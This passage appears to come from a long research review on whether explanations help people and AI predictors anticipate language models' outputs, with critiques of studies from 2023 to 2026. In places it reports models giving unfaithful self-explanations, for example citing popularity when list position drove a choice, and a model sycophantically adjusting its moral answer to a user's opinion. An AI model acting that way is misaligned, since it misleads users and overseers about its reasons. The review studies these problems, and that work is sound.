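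Each group had only ten people, so a few unusual participants could have changed the averages a lot. Ranking four broad categories is also much easier than predicting individual answers. Someone who knows that a model is bad at counting still doesn't know which counting questions it will get wrong.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how accurate an explanation needs to be. The earlier comparison of heat maps could not show this, because the maps differed in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness. The researchers created line graphs and a simulated AI that sorted them into two classes according to a pattern in one part of each graph. Because they knew which part mattered, they could make highlighting that covered all or only some of that part. The graphs had no real-world meaning, so people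 could not rely on prior knowledge.

Two hundred people practiced on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. They saw the highlighting throughout, and it overlapped with the correct region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. People predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 percent overlap than at 100 percent. The result for 85 percent was inconclusive, and accuracy was no worse at 55 percent than at 70. Making an explanation slightly more faithful may therefore not help people predict the AI's decisions, even though seriously wrong explanations make their predictions less accurate.

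Even when the highlighting was perfect, only some participants predicted much better than chance. Less accurate highlighting reduced the number of people who succeeded, instead of making everyone slightly worse. A moderate average score may therefore come from a few people who have found the rule and many who are guessing. The experiment had no group without highlighting, so it doesn't show how much the highlighting added to what people learned from feedback.

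Baer and colleagues also found that people's ratings correlated with better predictions only when the explanations were fully correct, which users normally cannot check.

Recent studies also show how much the results can depend on who takes part. *CoAX* (2026) had 335 people predict an AI's decisions with two kinds of feature-based explanation or none. It excluded another 165 people, about a third of those who signed up, before the main experiment because they failed a simple comprehension test. Such screening makes sense for testing whether an explanation can help people who understand the display, but the results may overstate how well the same explanation would work for everyone who might receive it.

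Some recent tests still can't separate the effect of an explanation from other ways of guessing the output. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used 20 texts from each of two collections, chosen so that the models classified about 80 to 90 percent of them correctly. Participants classified the texts themselves, then predicted a model's output while looking at an explanation of that output. The explanation showed how much each concept in the text had counted toward each class, so it could leak the answer. Because the models were usually right, people could also score well by classifying the texts correctly themselves.

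Researchers have also begun to compare feature weights with explanations that language models write themselves. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* put the weights into words to make the comparison easier. Poché and colleagues report that in this study and a related one by Hong and Roth, the models' own step-by-step reasoning was much more useful than feature weights for predicting the models' answers.

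## Experiments with language models that explain themselves

A language model's explanation in ordinary sentences can describe how two facts combine, which a list of separate feature weights cannot do. In 2023, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* reported the first test of whether people can use such explanations to predict a model's answers to changed questions. The target models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answered yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as whether a monkey would outlive a human.

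When an explanation implied an answer to the changed question, GPT-3.5 gave that answer 77 percent of the time and GPT-4 gave it 81 to 84 percent. The explanations therefore misled readers about one time in five.

Even that may overstate how much the explanations helped. The models answered about 76 percent of the original questions correctly. If they did as well on the changed questions, a reader who ignored the explanations but knew the right answers would have predicted the models' answers about 76 percent of the time. The study did not test predictions made without explanations, so it could not measure how much the explanations added. Readers also had no easy way to identify the reliable explanations, since people's ratings of an explanation's plausibility barely correlated with its precision.

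On a second task, the models chose which of two replies to an online post readers had preferred. They chose correctly only two-thirds of the time, but precision was higher, at 85 to 93 percent. GPT-4 rather than people predicted the models' choices, so the higher precision may be due to the change of predictor as much as to better explanations.

### A test with 28 people

In January 2026, Hong and Roth supplied the missing baseline, predictions made without an explanation. Their 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models often. The students predicted GPT-4's answers to changed versions of questions, first from the original question and answer alone and then again with GPT-4's explanation. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

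With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Without explanations, they were 38.6 points short of a perfect score, so the normalized gain was 2.0/38.6, or about 5 percent.

A gain this small could easily be chance. Each round had 700 predictions. If the two rounds were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

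$$\sqrt{\frac{.614 \times .386}{700} + \frac{.634 \times .366}{700}} \approx .026,$$

or 2.6 points, which is more than the gain itself.

The rounds were not independent, because people predicted the same answers twice. A paired analysis could give a smaller standard error, depending on how many predictions changed. If 100 changed, 57 from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong, the gain would still be 2 points, but the standard error would be about 1.4. If only 30 changed, 22 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, the standard error would be about 0.8 and the gain would be hard to attribute to chance. However, predictions by the same person or about the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so 700 predictions carry less information than 700 independent ones.

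The kind of question mattered much more than the explanation. Hong and Roth changed the questions in seven ways and collected 100 predictions for each type of change in each round.

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a related question | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a related question | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a related question | 58% | 58% |
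| An "if" clause reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| The question included extra facts | 76% | 82% |
| A similar term replaced the key term | 76% | 80% |
| A word such as "all" became "some" | 82% | 84% |

People did best on the last three kinds. In the full set of questions, the model's answer changed in only 35 to 40 percent of those cases, compared with about half of the others, so predicting the same answer again was a better strategy there. People did worst when an "if" clause reversed an assumption. In one question, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, and participants had to predict its answer if someone had modified the Oscars to match the pins' size, shape and weight.

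Participants also wrote down how they reached each prediction. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the new question. For example, one GPT-4 explanation mentioned programs that give eligible students free or cheaper lunches. A participant inferred from the eligibility rule that, by GPT-4's account, few American students were guaranteed a school lunch.

In other cases, the new question changed a fact that the explanation had not mentioned. GPT-4 had said that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The next question altered the conditions, and the participant could not tell whether the model would still say yes.

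Some people abandoned correct predictions because an explanation contained a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Hong and Roth give the example of a participant who read GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Such details may be one reason confidence rose so much more clearly than accuracy.

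### Predictors that can decline to answer

In the same study, explanations seemed to help AI predictors far more than people. On average, they raised the accuracy of a weaker predictor, GPT-3.5, by about 30 points and that of a stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. But the AI predictors could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, while the people always had to choose yes or no.

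This rule has a large effect. On the questions that GPT-4 wrote, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy from 47.6 to 80.7 percent. But the predictor answered only 57 percent of the questions without explanations, compared with 91 percent with them. On the questions it answered, its accuracy rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 percent.

Answering more questions at the same accuracy is a benefit, but the scoring exaggerates it. If the weaker predictor had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its gain in accuracy would have been half the reported one, from about 69 to 85 percent. The same adjustment cuts the stronger predictor's gain on these questions from 15 points to about 7.

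### Eighteen newer models

Mayne and colleagues required their AI predictors to answer every time. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of original and changed inputs. Explanations improved prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11 to 37 percent.

Larger models explained themselves better only up to a point. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalized gain rose steadily from 11 percent for the smallest model to 36 percent for the largest. But GPT-5.2 did no better than the smaller GPT-5 mini, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference.

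Most of these gains remained when the explanations came from other models that had given the same answer, so the gains do not show that the models have much self-knowledge. For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with explanations from other families of models. For the Gemma 3 models, the figures were 35.0 and 33.2 percent.

Across the five families, a model's own explanation added between 1.7 and 4.3 points of normalized gain. The predictors had only about 28 points of accuracy left to gain, so even the 4.3-point gain amounts to roughly 1.2 more correct predictions in every 100. An outside model given only the question and the answer could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit.

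The remaining tenth can still matter in a particular case. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that the employee had joined recently, while Claude's cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the altered version of the case, the employee had been at the company longer and had more education. All five predictors correctly predicted the target model's answer when they read its own explanation, and all five were wrong when they read the other model's.

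Explanations can also mislead every predictor. In about 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the target model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Its stated principle gave readers no reason to expect it to swerve.

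The figure of 6 to 15 percent probably overstates how often explanations cause such errors, because Mayne and colleagues counted every case in which all five predictors were wrong with the explanation, including any they would have got wrong without it. When the task was to guess people's incomes, such errors were more common if the person's education or occupation was changed, but changing race, sex or age made no difference, so the errors do not look like attempts to hide prejudice.

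### Reasoning before the answer and justifying it afterward

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* found no clear difference in precision between reasoning written before an answer and justifications written after it. In Hong and Roth's experiment with AI predictors, justifications did slightly better. One might expect the earlier reasoning to be a better guide to a model's behavior, since only reasoning written before an answer can influence it.

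Their second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, reached a very different result. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini used an explanation of one model's answer to predict that model's answer to another question about the same passage. For 1,204 pairs of questions, the table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions as a range across the three models.

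| What the predictor saw | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential parts of the passage, put into fluent prose by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

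Step-by-step reasoning helped partly because it revealed information about the passage. One question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the target model would answer 1890. In its reasoning, the target model noted that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Given this reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would find no answer. This comes close to leakage, because the reasoning almost states the output that GPT-5-mini had to predict.

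Reasoning from one model also helped GPT-5-mini predict the other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on which model had done the reasoning.

By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' short explanations to the user helped predictors more than the full reasoning did. The relevant facts may have been harder to find in the reasoning, which averaged 722 words, than in the explanations, which averaged 135. Together, these experiments suggest that whether a text comes before or after the answer matters less than whether predictors can easily find the fact they need in it.

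### Surprising behavior in real conversations

A long conversation contains thousands of facts that might matter, far more than the short list in a patient description. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues studied unexpected behavior in such conversations. A predictor read the conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. The target models' own explanations did not help any of the five AI predictors.

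One of the examples suggests why. Someone asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 attempts, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Someone who had read the reasoning would have expected the model to pick the show wherever it was on the list.

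If a model's own account leaves out the real cause, an investigator might look inside the model instead. As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools for reading them. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen word. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into separate features, each with a short label. In earlier research, all three had helped investigators find odd behaviors deliberately trained into models.

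None of the tools helped predictors with natural behavior. The researchers measured how often a predictor rated an edit that changed the behavior as more likely to do so than an edit that did not. For the target model Gemma-3-27B, Claude Opus 4.8 scored .814 from the conversation alone and between .808 and .812 with the tools. GPT-5.5 did not improve with the tools either. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the written descriptions, falling from .793 to .654.

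The tools often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behavior, the written descriptions that the predictor chose to read stated the causal link in only 3 of 479 cases. Predictors seem to have inferred from the missing link that the edit was irrelevant. With the written descriptions, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that changed the behavior and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that did not.

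The descriptions could also mislead, as a persuasive explanation can. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor predicted that changing the default setting would make no difference. When given only the conversation, the same predictor identified where the name came from.

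Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools worked better in earlier studies because those studies tested behaviors that researchers had trained into a model. Such a behavior may produce activations about something absent from the conversation, which makes it stand out. The causes of natural behavior were usually in the prompt, where any predictor could read them. The result is weaker evidence about behavior with no visible cause in the text. The researchers also did not let predictors alter the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict.

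### Training models to give more useful explanations

Developers can also train a model to write explanations that make its behavior easier to predict. Hase and Potts gave a model a question with a hint, and a predictor read the model's reasoning and tried to predict the model's answer without the hint. If the predictor was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning until the predictor got it right, up to ten times. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the successful versions and less like the failures.

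In one test item, a wife asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model's reasoning noted her opinion but gave other reasons for agreeing with her. After training, the model still agreed with her, but it wrote that it would normally say yes and would adjust its response "to align with your perspective", so a reader could tell that her opinion had changed the answer.

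This training produced the 35-point gain in the G-mean on hints. Before training, the predictor detected only 12 percent of the answers that hints had changed on a set of logic problems. Afterward, it detected 87 percent, with false alarms in less than 3 percent of the other cases. The improvement carried over to hints the model had not seen in training, but hardly at all to hints that argued against an answer, where the score rose from 53 to 57 percent.

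The 2-point gain on general questions came from better explanations in only two of the four main datasets, where the benefit of reading the reasoning rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 in one and 3.0 in the other. In the remaining two, the model's answers simply became easier to guess. Training on hints did not help with general questions, or vice versa.

The method did not help with questions from MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge. Hase and Potts take this to mean that explanations help more with tasks that apply a skill than with tasks that test specific facts, and they cite Limpijankit and colleagues (2025), *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, in support. This makes sense because an explanation of a moral judgment may state a principle that covers the next case, while an explanation of one historical fact may contain nothing about another.

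Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a particular edit would change what they had just done, rather than to explain themselves. The training examples covered thousands of different behaviors, and the models' improvement extended well beyond those behaviors. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted for nearly every hint that removing it would change its answer. After training, which included no hints, the model was more accurate. When the hint was a user's opinion on a moral question, it recognized 82 percent of the cases in which the opinion had changed its answer and wrongly reported an effect in 9 percent of the others. It did less well with hints planted in exam questions, where it still wrongly reported an effect about half the time.

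The trained models roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and read the same conversations. They also showed no sign of introspection. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples of Qwen3-8B's behavior, it predicted Qwen3-8B as well as Qwen3-8B predicted itself. Both had apparently learned from the record of past behavior, like a formula fitted to a model's answers. This seems at odds with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations, although they compared explanations rather than trained predictors.

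Training models to write full explanations of the same behaviors worked less well. The new explanations helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which made strong predictors less accurate.

### Why the results differ

The results depend partly on the task. Even within Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the average normalized gain ranged from 43 percent for diabetes to 6 percent for moral dilemmas. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, explanations of its moral choices made predictions much worse, with a normalized gain of −30 percent. In a smaller test with questions about social stereotypes, two models had gains of only 3 and 9 percent. An explanation of a medical opinion can name the few test results that decided it, but explanations of other choices would rarely mention that a show came first on a list or that, in a moral dilemma, the men die whichever way the car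 goes.

The results also depend on how the inputs are changed. In a test with hints, the predictor already knows which part of the prompt might have affected the model's answer, so the explanation only has to show whether it did. In a more general test, the explanation has to cover a change that the model could not have predicted when writing it. Training can therefore help a lot in tests with hints but very little in more general ones.

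Strong predictors usually gain less from explanations, as they did in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, because they predict more correctly without them and an explanation can make some of those correct predictions wrong. Karvonen and colleagues used difficult conversations and a very strong main predictor, so an explanation was unlikely to help much unless it contained information that the conversation did not.

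This pattern does not explain the small gain for people. Without explanations, Hong and Roth's volunteers were right 61 percent of the time, slightly less often than the weakest of Mayne and colleagues' AI predictors, so they had plenty of room to improve. But they gained 2 points, while that predictor gained 12. The two studies used different questions and target models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether people make less use of explanations or were given less useful ones. The questions that GPT-4 wrote allow a closer comparison. On those, people gained 1 point, while the AI predictors gained about 7 and 16 points after the adjustment for declined answers. People made only 100 predictions in each round, however, so their true gain could easily be several points higher or lower.

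Nearly all the 2026 results above come from AI predictors. The human data consist of 1,400 predictions by 28 students about GPT-4, a model from 2023. The gains for AI predictors show that self-explanations often contain usable information about what a model will do, but people who read the same explanations may not use that information.

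## When predicting a model shows that one understands it

Hong and Roth's volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers barely better with its explanations than without them. One might conclude that the explanations taught them nothing about GPT-4, and that an AI predictor with a large gain has learned a lot. Both conclusions rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Anyone who understands a model can predict what it will do.
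2. Anyone who can predict what a model will do understands it.
3. If an explanation does not improve someone's predictions, it gave them no understanding.

Premise 3 is stronger than premise 1 because it is true only if even a small gain in understanding raises measured accuracy. Researchers who run simulatability tests usually accept only part of the argument. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* starts from the idea that an ideal explanation lets people infer how a model handles different inputs, which is close to premise 1. Hong and Roth measure "model understanding" by accuracy on changed questions, but add that an explanation can improve predictions without faithfully describing the model's internal process.

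### Explanation and prediction in philosophy

Philosophers of science debated similar premises in the mid-twentieth century. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) described an explanation as a deduction from general laws and particular facts. Suppose a water pipe bursts on a cold night. The explanation is that water expands when it freezes and the temperature fell far below freezing. Anyone who had known this in time could have predicted the burst. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened.

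In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel split the symmetry between explanation and prediction into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but conceded that the second, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, was open to doubt.

Two well-known cases count against the claim that whatever lets one predict something also explains it. One can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer's fall does not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. One can also calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

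Both cases also occur in simulatability tests. Someone who answers a question correctly and assumes that the model will do the same is using their own answer as a barometer. The facts of the question lead the person and the model to the same answer, so the method works until the model makes a mistake. A justification that a model writes after answering is like the flagpole's shadow. The answer shapes the justification, and a reader can infer the answer from the justification without learning what produced the answer.

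Michael Scriven attacked the claim that Hempel defended in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959), using the example of paresis, a form of brain damage that occurs only in people with untreated syphilis. Scriven argued that a patient's earlier syphilis explains the paresis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knew only about the syphilis should have predicted that this patient would not. Hempel replied that the syphilis is only part of an explanation. He compared it to buying a sweepstake ticket, which is necessary for winning but does not explain why one buyer won.

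Hempel's reply works for paresis if some further fact separates the patients who develop it from those who don't. It works less well for language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the same model can give different outputs to identical inputs. If a program picks each word partly at random, someone who knows everything about the model can predict the probability of each answer but not which answer it will give. Premise 1 then holds only in the weaker form that someone who understands the model can give accurate probabilities.

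Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand". Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) note in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can use a refrigerator's controls well without knowing how the refrigeration cycle works. Premise 2 is true almost by definition if understanding a model means knowing what it will do, but false if it means knowing what produces the model's answers. The difference matters when conditions change, because someone who relies on a barometer-like sign cannot know when it will stop working.

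### Knowing the rule and failing to apply it

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from an experiment by Popowski and colleagues, in which 1,250 people tried to predict 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Some algorithms only counted certain terms, while others used a language model. Participants saw a feed in ranked order, with no description of the algorithm, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Those who had worked out the rule completely were right 97.5 percent of the time.

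The rule was easy to apply in this task because people only had to compare two posts. Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm only if it uses a concept that they know, that forms a single idea, and that they apply in the same way as the algorithm. When an algorithm failed any of these conditions, accuracy was close to chance, even if the algorithm was simple. The last condition limits premise 1, because someone might know that an algorithm favors angry posts and still predict it badly if they classify different posts as angry than the algorithm does.

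People can also understand a system in general terms without being able to predict its next move. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), 69 people watched an AI play a version of four-in-a-row and predicted which of the board's 36 squares it would choose. About half of them saw a redesigned version of the charts that explained its moves. They gave better accounts of how the AI played than the others did, but their predictions were no better. This is partly because of how the researchers scored the accounts, giving 15 points for noticing that the AI ignored its opponent's moves and only 2 for noticing that it chose squares with high scores. Knowing that the AI ignores its opponent helps people judge how well it plays, but isn't enough to predict which square it will choose.

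Research on clinical judgment raises a more general objection, which is that a person can know which facts should count and still give them different weights from one case to the next. The doctors in Einhorn's study recorded features of biopsy slides that predicted survival, but their overall ratings hardly predicted it. Kenneth Hammond and David Summers (1972), in *Cognitive Control*, argued that knowing how a task works and controlling the use of that knowledge are separate abilities. *Whose Alignment?* cites a 2003 study by Smith and colleagues in which practitioners' decisions differed from their organizations' guidelines.

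AI predictors may have the same problem. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether language models could tell true statements from false ones, including statements containing "not". Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states could do this almost perfectly for every model. But several models that had not yet been trained as assistants did not use this information in their answers. Further training corrected this. Testing only their answers before that training would have missed the information in their internal states.

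### Separating a bad explanation from unreliable execution

If people can learn from an explanation without predicting any better, premise 3 is false. A researcher who finds no gain then needs to know whether the explanation was bad or whether people could not apply what they had learned. The lens model equation can be used to distinguish the two: $G$ stays low when a bad explanation leaves people's weights mismatched with the target model's, while $R_s$ is low when people apply what they learned inconsistently.

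Suppose people use eight facts about each loan applicant to predict the score a language model will give that applicant. A weighted sum of the facts predicts the model's scores well, with $R_e = .90$, and $C$ is 0. Without an explanation, people use poor weights but apply them consistently. Explanation A only repeats what they already believed. Explanation B gives the model's real weights, but people find eight unfamiliar weights hard to combine and apply them inconsistently.

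| | $G$ | $R_s$ | People's accuracy, $G R_e R_s$ | Formula fitted to their predictions, $G R_e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | .50 | .90 | .405 | .45 |
| Explanation A | .50 | .90 | .405 | .45 |
| Explanation B | .90 | .50 | .405 | .81 |

An ordinary simulatability test would show no gain from either explanation. But after Explanation B, a formula fitted to people's own predictions would correlate .81 with the model's scores, so people know more about the model than their inconsistent predictions show. They might need only a calculator to apply that knowledge consistently. After Explanation A, the same kind of formula would correlate only .45, and the researcher would have to find a better explanation.

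The eight-feature pricing formula in the apartment experiment may be a real case of this kind. People who saw all its weights predicted its prices less accurately than people who saw none, although the weights were exactly right. They may have tried to use the weights and made mistakes, or given up and guessed. The reported averages don't show which.

No simulatability experiment appears to have reported $G$ and $R_s$ for its predictors. Laubrock uses the lens model to study language models as judges of texts, and *Whose Alignment?* uses it to compare models with organizations. The closest precedent is older work on automated decision aids. In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance*, people judged a situation with the help of an automated aid of varying quality and received information about the aid based on lens model measures. *Trust, automation, and feedback* describes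 the general idea as using such measures to inform one judge about another's policies and performance. Such feedback is a kind of explanation of an automated judge, but the aim was to improve people's own judgments and their trust in the aid, not to test whether they could predict its output.

One obstacle is that the analysis requires many predictions from each person. Hong and Roth's volunteers each made 25 per round. If Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 or 20 cases per cue holds, a test with eight cues would need 120 to 160 from each person. With too few predictions, the fitted weights partly reflect chance, which makes $R_s$ look too high and $G$ too low. Erratic predictors would then look like misinformed ones, even though the analysis is meant to distinguish them. Giving people some items twice would provide a separate check on their consistency.

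Researchers would also need to report $C$, because an explanation that correctly teaches people how two facts combine can lower $R_s$ without making their predictions erratic.

Asking people which facts they think the model weighs most would be quicker than having them predict its behavior, and it could show whether they had taken in an explanation even if they could not apply it. But people only partly know how they weigh facts in their own judgments. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the weights people report can differ from those inferred from their judgments because they lack insight, because they judge inconsistently, or because the researcher measured the cues differently from how people perceived them.

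### Other reasons for finding no gain

An average can hide a real effect of explanations. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), explanations brought people's responses closer to an AI's classifications when the AI was wrong, but moved them slightly further away when it was right. Suppose an AI is right in nine of every ten test cases. If explanations made people 9 points better at predicting its errors and 1 point worse at predicting its right answers, their average score would not change.

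Scoring only yes-or-no predictions can also hide what a predictor knows. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Claude Opus 4.6 had written some of the messages, but it identified at most 14 percent of its own as AI-written. Its confidence ratings still separated the AI's messages from the students', with a score of .69 to .90 depending on the prompt, where .5 is no better than guessing. The ratings contained useful information, but the model's threshold for answering "AI" was far too high. Similarly, a person may learn from an explanation that one change is more likely than another to alter a model's answer, but still think both are unlikely to do so. The researcher will see that gain only by asking for probabilities.

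Reading an explanation carefully can even lower a predictor's score. In one case from *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the target model stated in its reasoning that El Temür had supposedly poisoned a man called Kusala. The next question was who was thought to have killed a different man, Tugh Temür. Without the reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the target model would answer "El Temür". With it, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would find no answer, which was a sensible inference from the text but wrong.

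An explanation may also be accurate but too hard for its readers to understand. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the extreme example of a model's raw weights, which are perfectly faithful but hardly help people predict anything. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise argue that a faithful explanation can be too technical to act on. In this case, premise 3 correctly implies that the readers gained no understanding, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from it that the explanation contained nothing to understand.

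### Predicting without understanding

Nearly everyone can predict what a flush toilet will do when they press the handle. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as toilets, zippers and cylinder locks, and then to write a step-by-step account of how each one worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to write these accounts. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker or absent when people rated their knowledge of film plots or of procedures such as baking, so it was not just general overconfidence.

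This is evidence against premise 2 if understanding includes knowing how something works. It is also a reason not to settle the matter by asking people whether they understand a model. They might answer more realistically if they first had to write down how they think the model decides, although Rozenblit and Keil studied household devices, not AI systems.

People may not even need to know an AI system's usual behavior in any detail to predict what it will do. Someone who always guessed "bad" would have predicted nearly all of DeepSeek-v3.2's opinions of the loan applicants. Leakage can also produce a high score. In the experiment with social media feeds, about 8 percent of participants scored 80 percent or more even though they described the algorithm poorly or incorrectly.

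AI predictors often succeed by doing the target model's task themselves. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for comparing explanations based on *concepts*, which are patterns in a model's internal calculations that researchers label with related words. An AI predictor reads a description of the task, sees examples of the target model's answers with or without explanations, and predicts the target model's answers to new texts. Explanations made no detectable difference when the predictor, GPT-4o-mini, saw the real names of the possible answers, but they clearly helped when labels such as "Class_0" replaced those names.

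In September 2026, Poché and colleagues extended the method to word weights and written justifications, using six collections of texts and four AI predictors. In these tests, the predictors often scored above 70 percent without any explanations. For three of the four, concept explanations typically raised scores by only 1 to 3 points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to do worse with explanations.

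The film reviews give the clearest sign that the predictors were classifying the text themselves rather than predicting the target model. Every predictor matched the reviews' true labels more than 90 percent of the time when given only the task description and the class names. But the predictors matched the target model's answers only 45 to 53 percent of the time, whatever else they saw. The target model was right about only half of these reviews, so someone who just classified the reviews would have got the same result.

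The quality of an explanation also made surprisingly little difference. In a test with short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another method's main concept for that class used words such as "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", which counted against it. Predictors averaged .712 with either method. Explanations helped most on a collection with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, probably because predictors could not easily solve the task themselves.

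Hiding the class names did not solve the problem. The explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for scored about 2 points higher than the best real method and about 14 points higher than the test without explanations. So some of the benefit of explanations in the 2025 study may have come from clues to the hidden names.

Poché and colleagues do not claim that predictors ignore explanations altogether. Their predictors were fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. Larger models might make more use of an explanation, but they would also be better at solving the task without one.

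Training a predictor on explanations is one way to look for knowledge that goes beyond a single prompt. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* trained small models to imitate a target model from its answers alone or from its answers with explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation. The most influential sentence in a passage had helped GPT-5-mini considerably when included in the prompt, but that benefit did not carry over to training.

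### Whether AI predictors can stand in for people

Most recent tests use AI predictors, so it matters whether their results also apply to people. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-4 | A person and GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | .504 | .486 | .339 |
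| Preferred replies to online posts | .265 | .296 | .058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. However, the people had passed a qualifying exam and were judging whether an explanation logically implied an answer, which is a more constrained task than guessing what a model will do.

Hong and Roth found much weaker agreement between people and their AI predictor when people had to guess. The two made the same prediction 60.1 percent of the time without explanations and 59.1 percent with them. If each answered yes about half the time, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about .2. Some of the mismatches may be missing predictions rather than disagreements, because the AI predictors in this study could decline to answer.

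An AI predictor could still be useful if it disagreed with people about individual items but ranked explanations in the same order. Poché and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that nobody has proved that their method ranks explanations as people do.

### When people can learn to predict well

Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied the skilled intuitions of firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting experts' judgment. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to skill because people can be confident without meeting either condition.

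They also describe how feedback can mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor was known for accurately predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but he misunderstood why his predictions came true. He examined patients' tongues by touch and did not wash his hands in between, so he infected the people whose illness he predicted.

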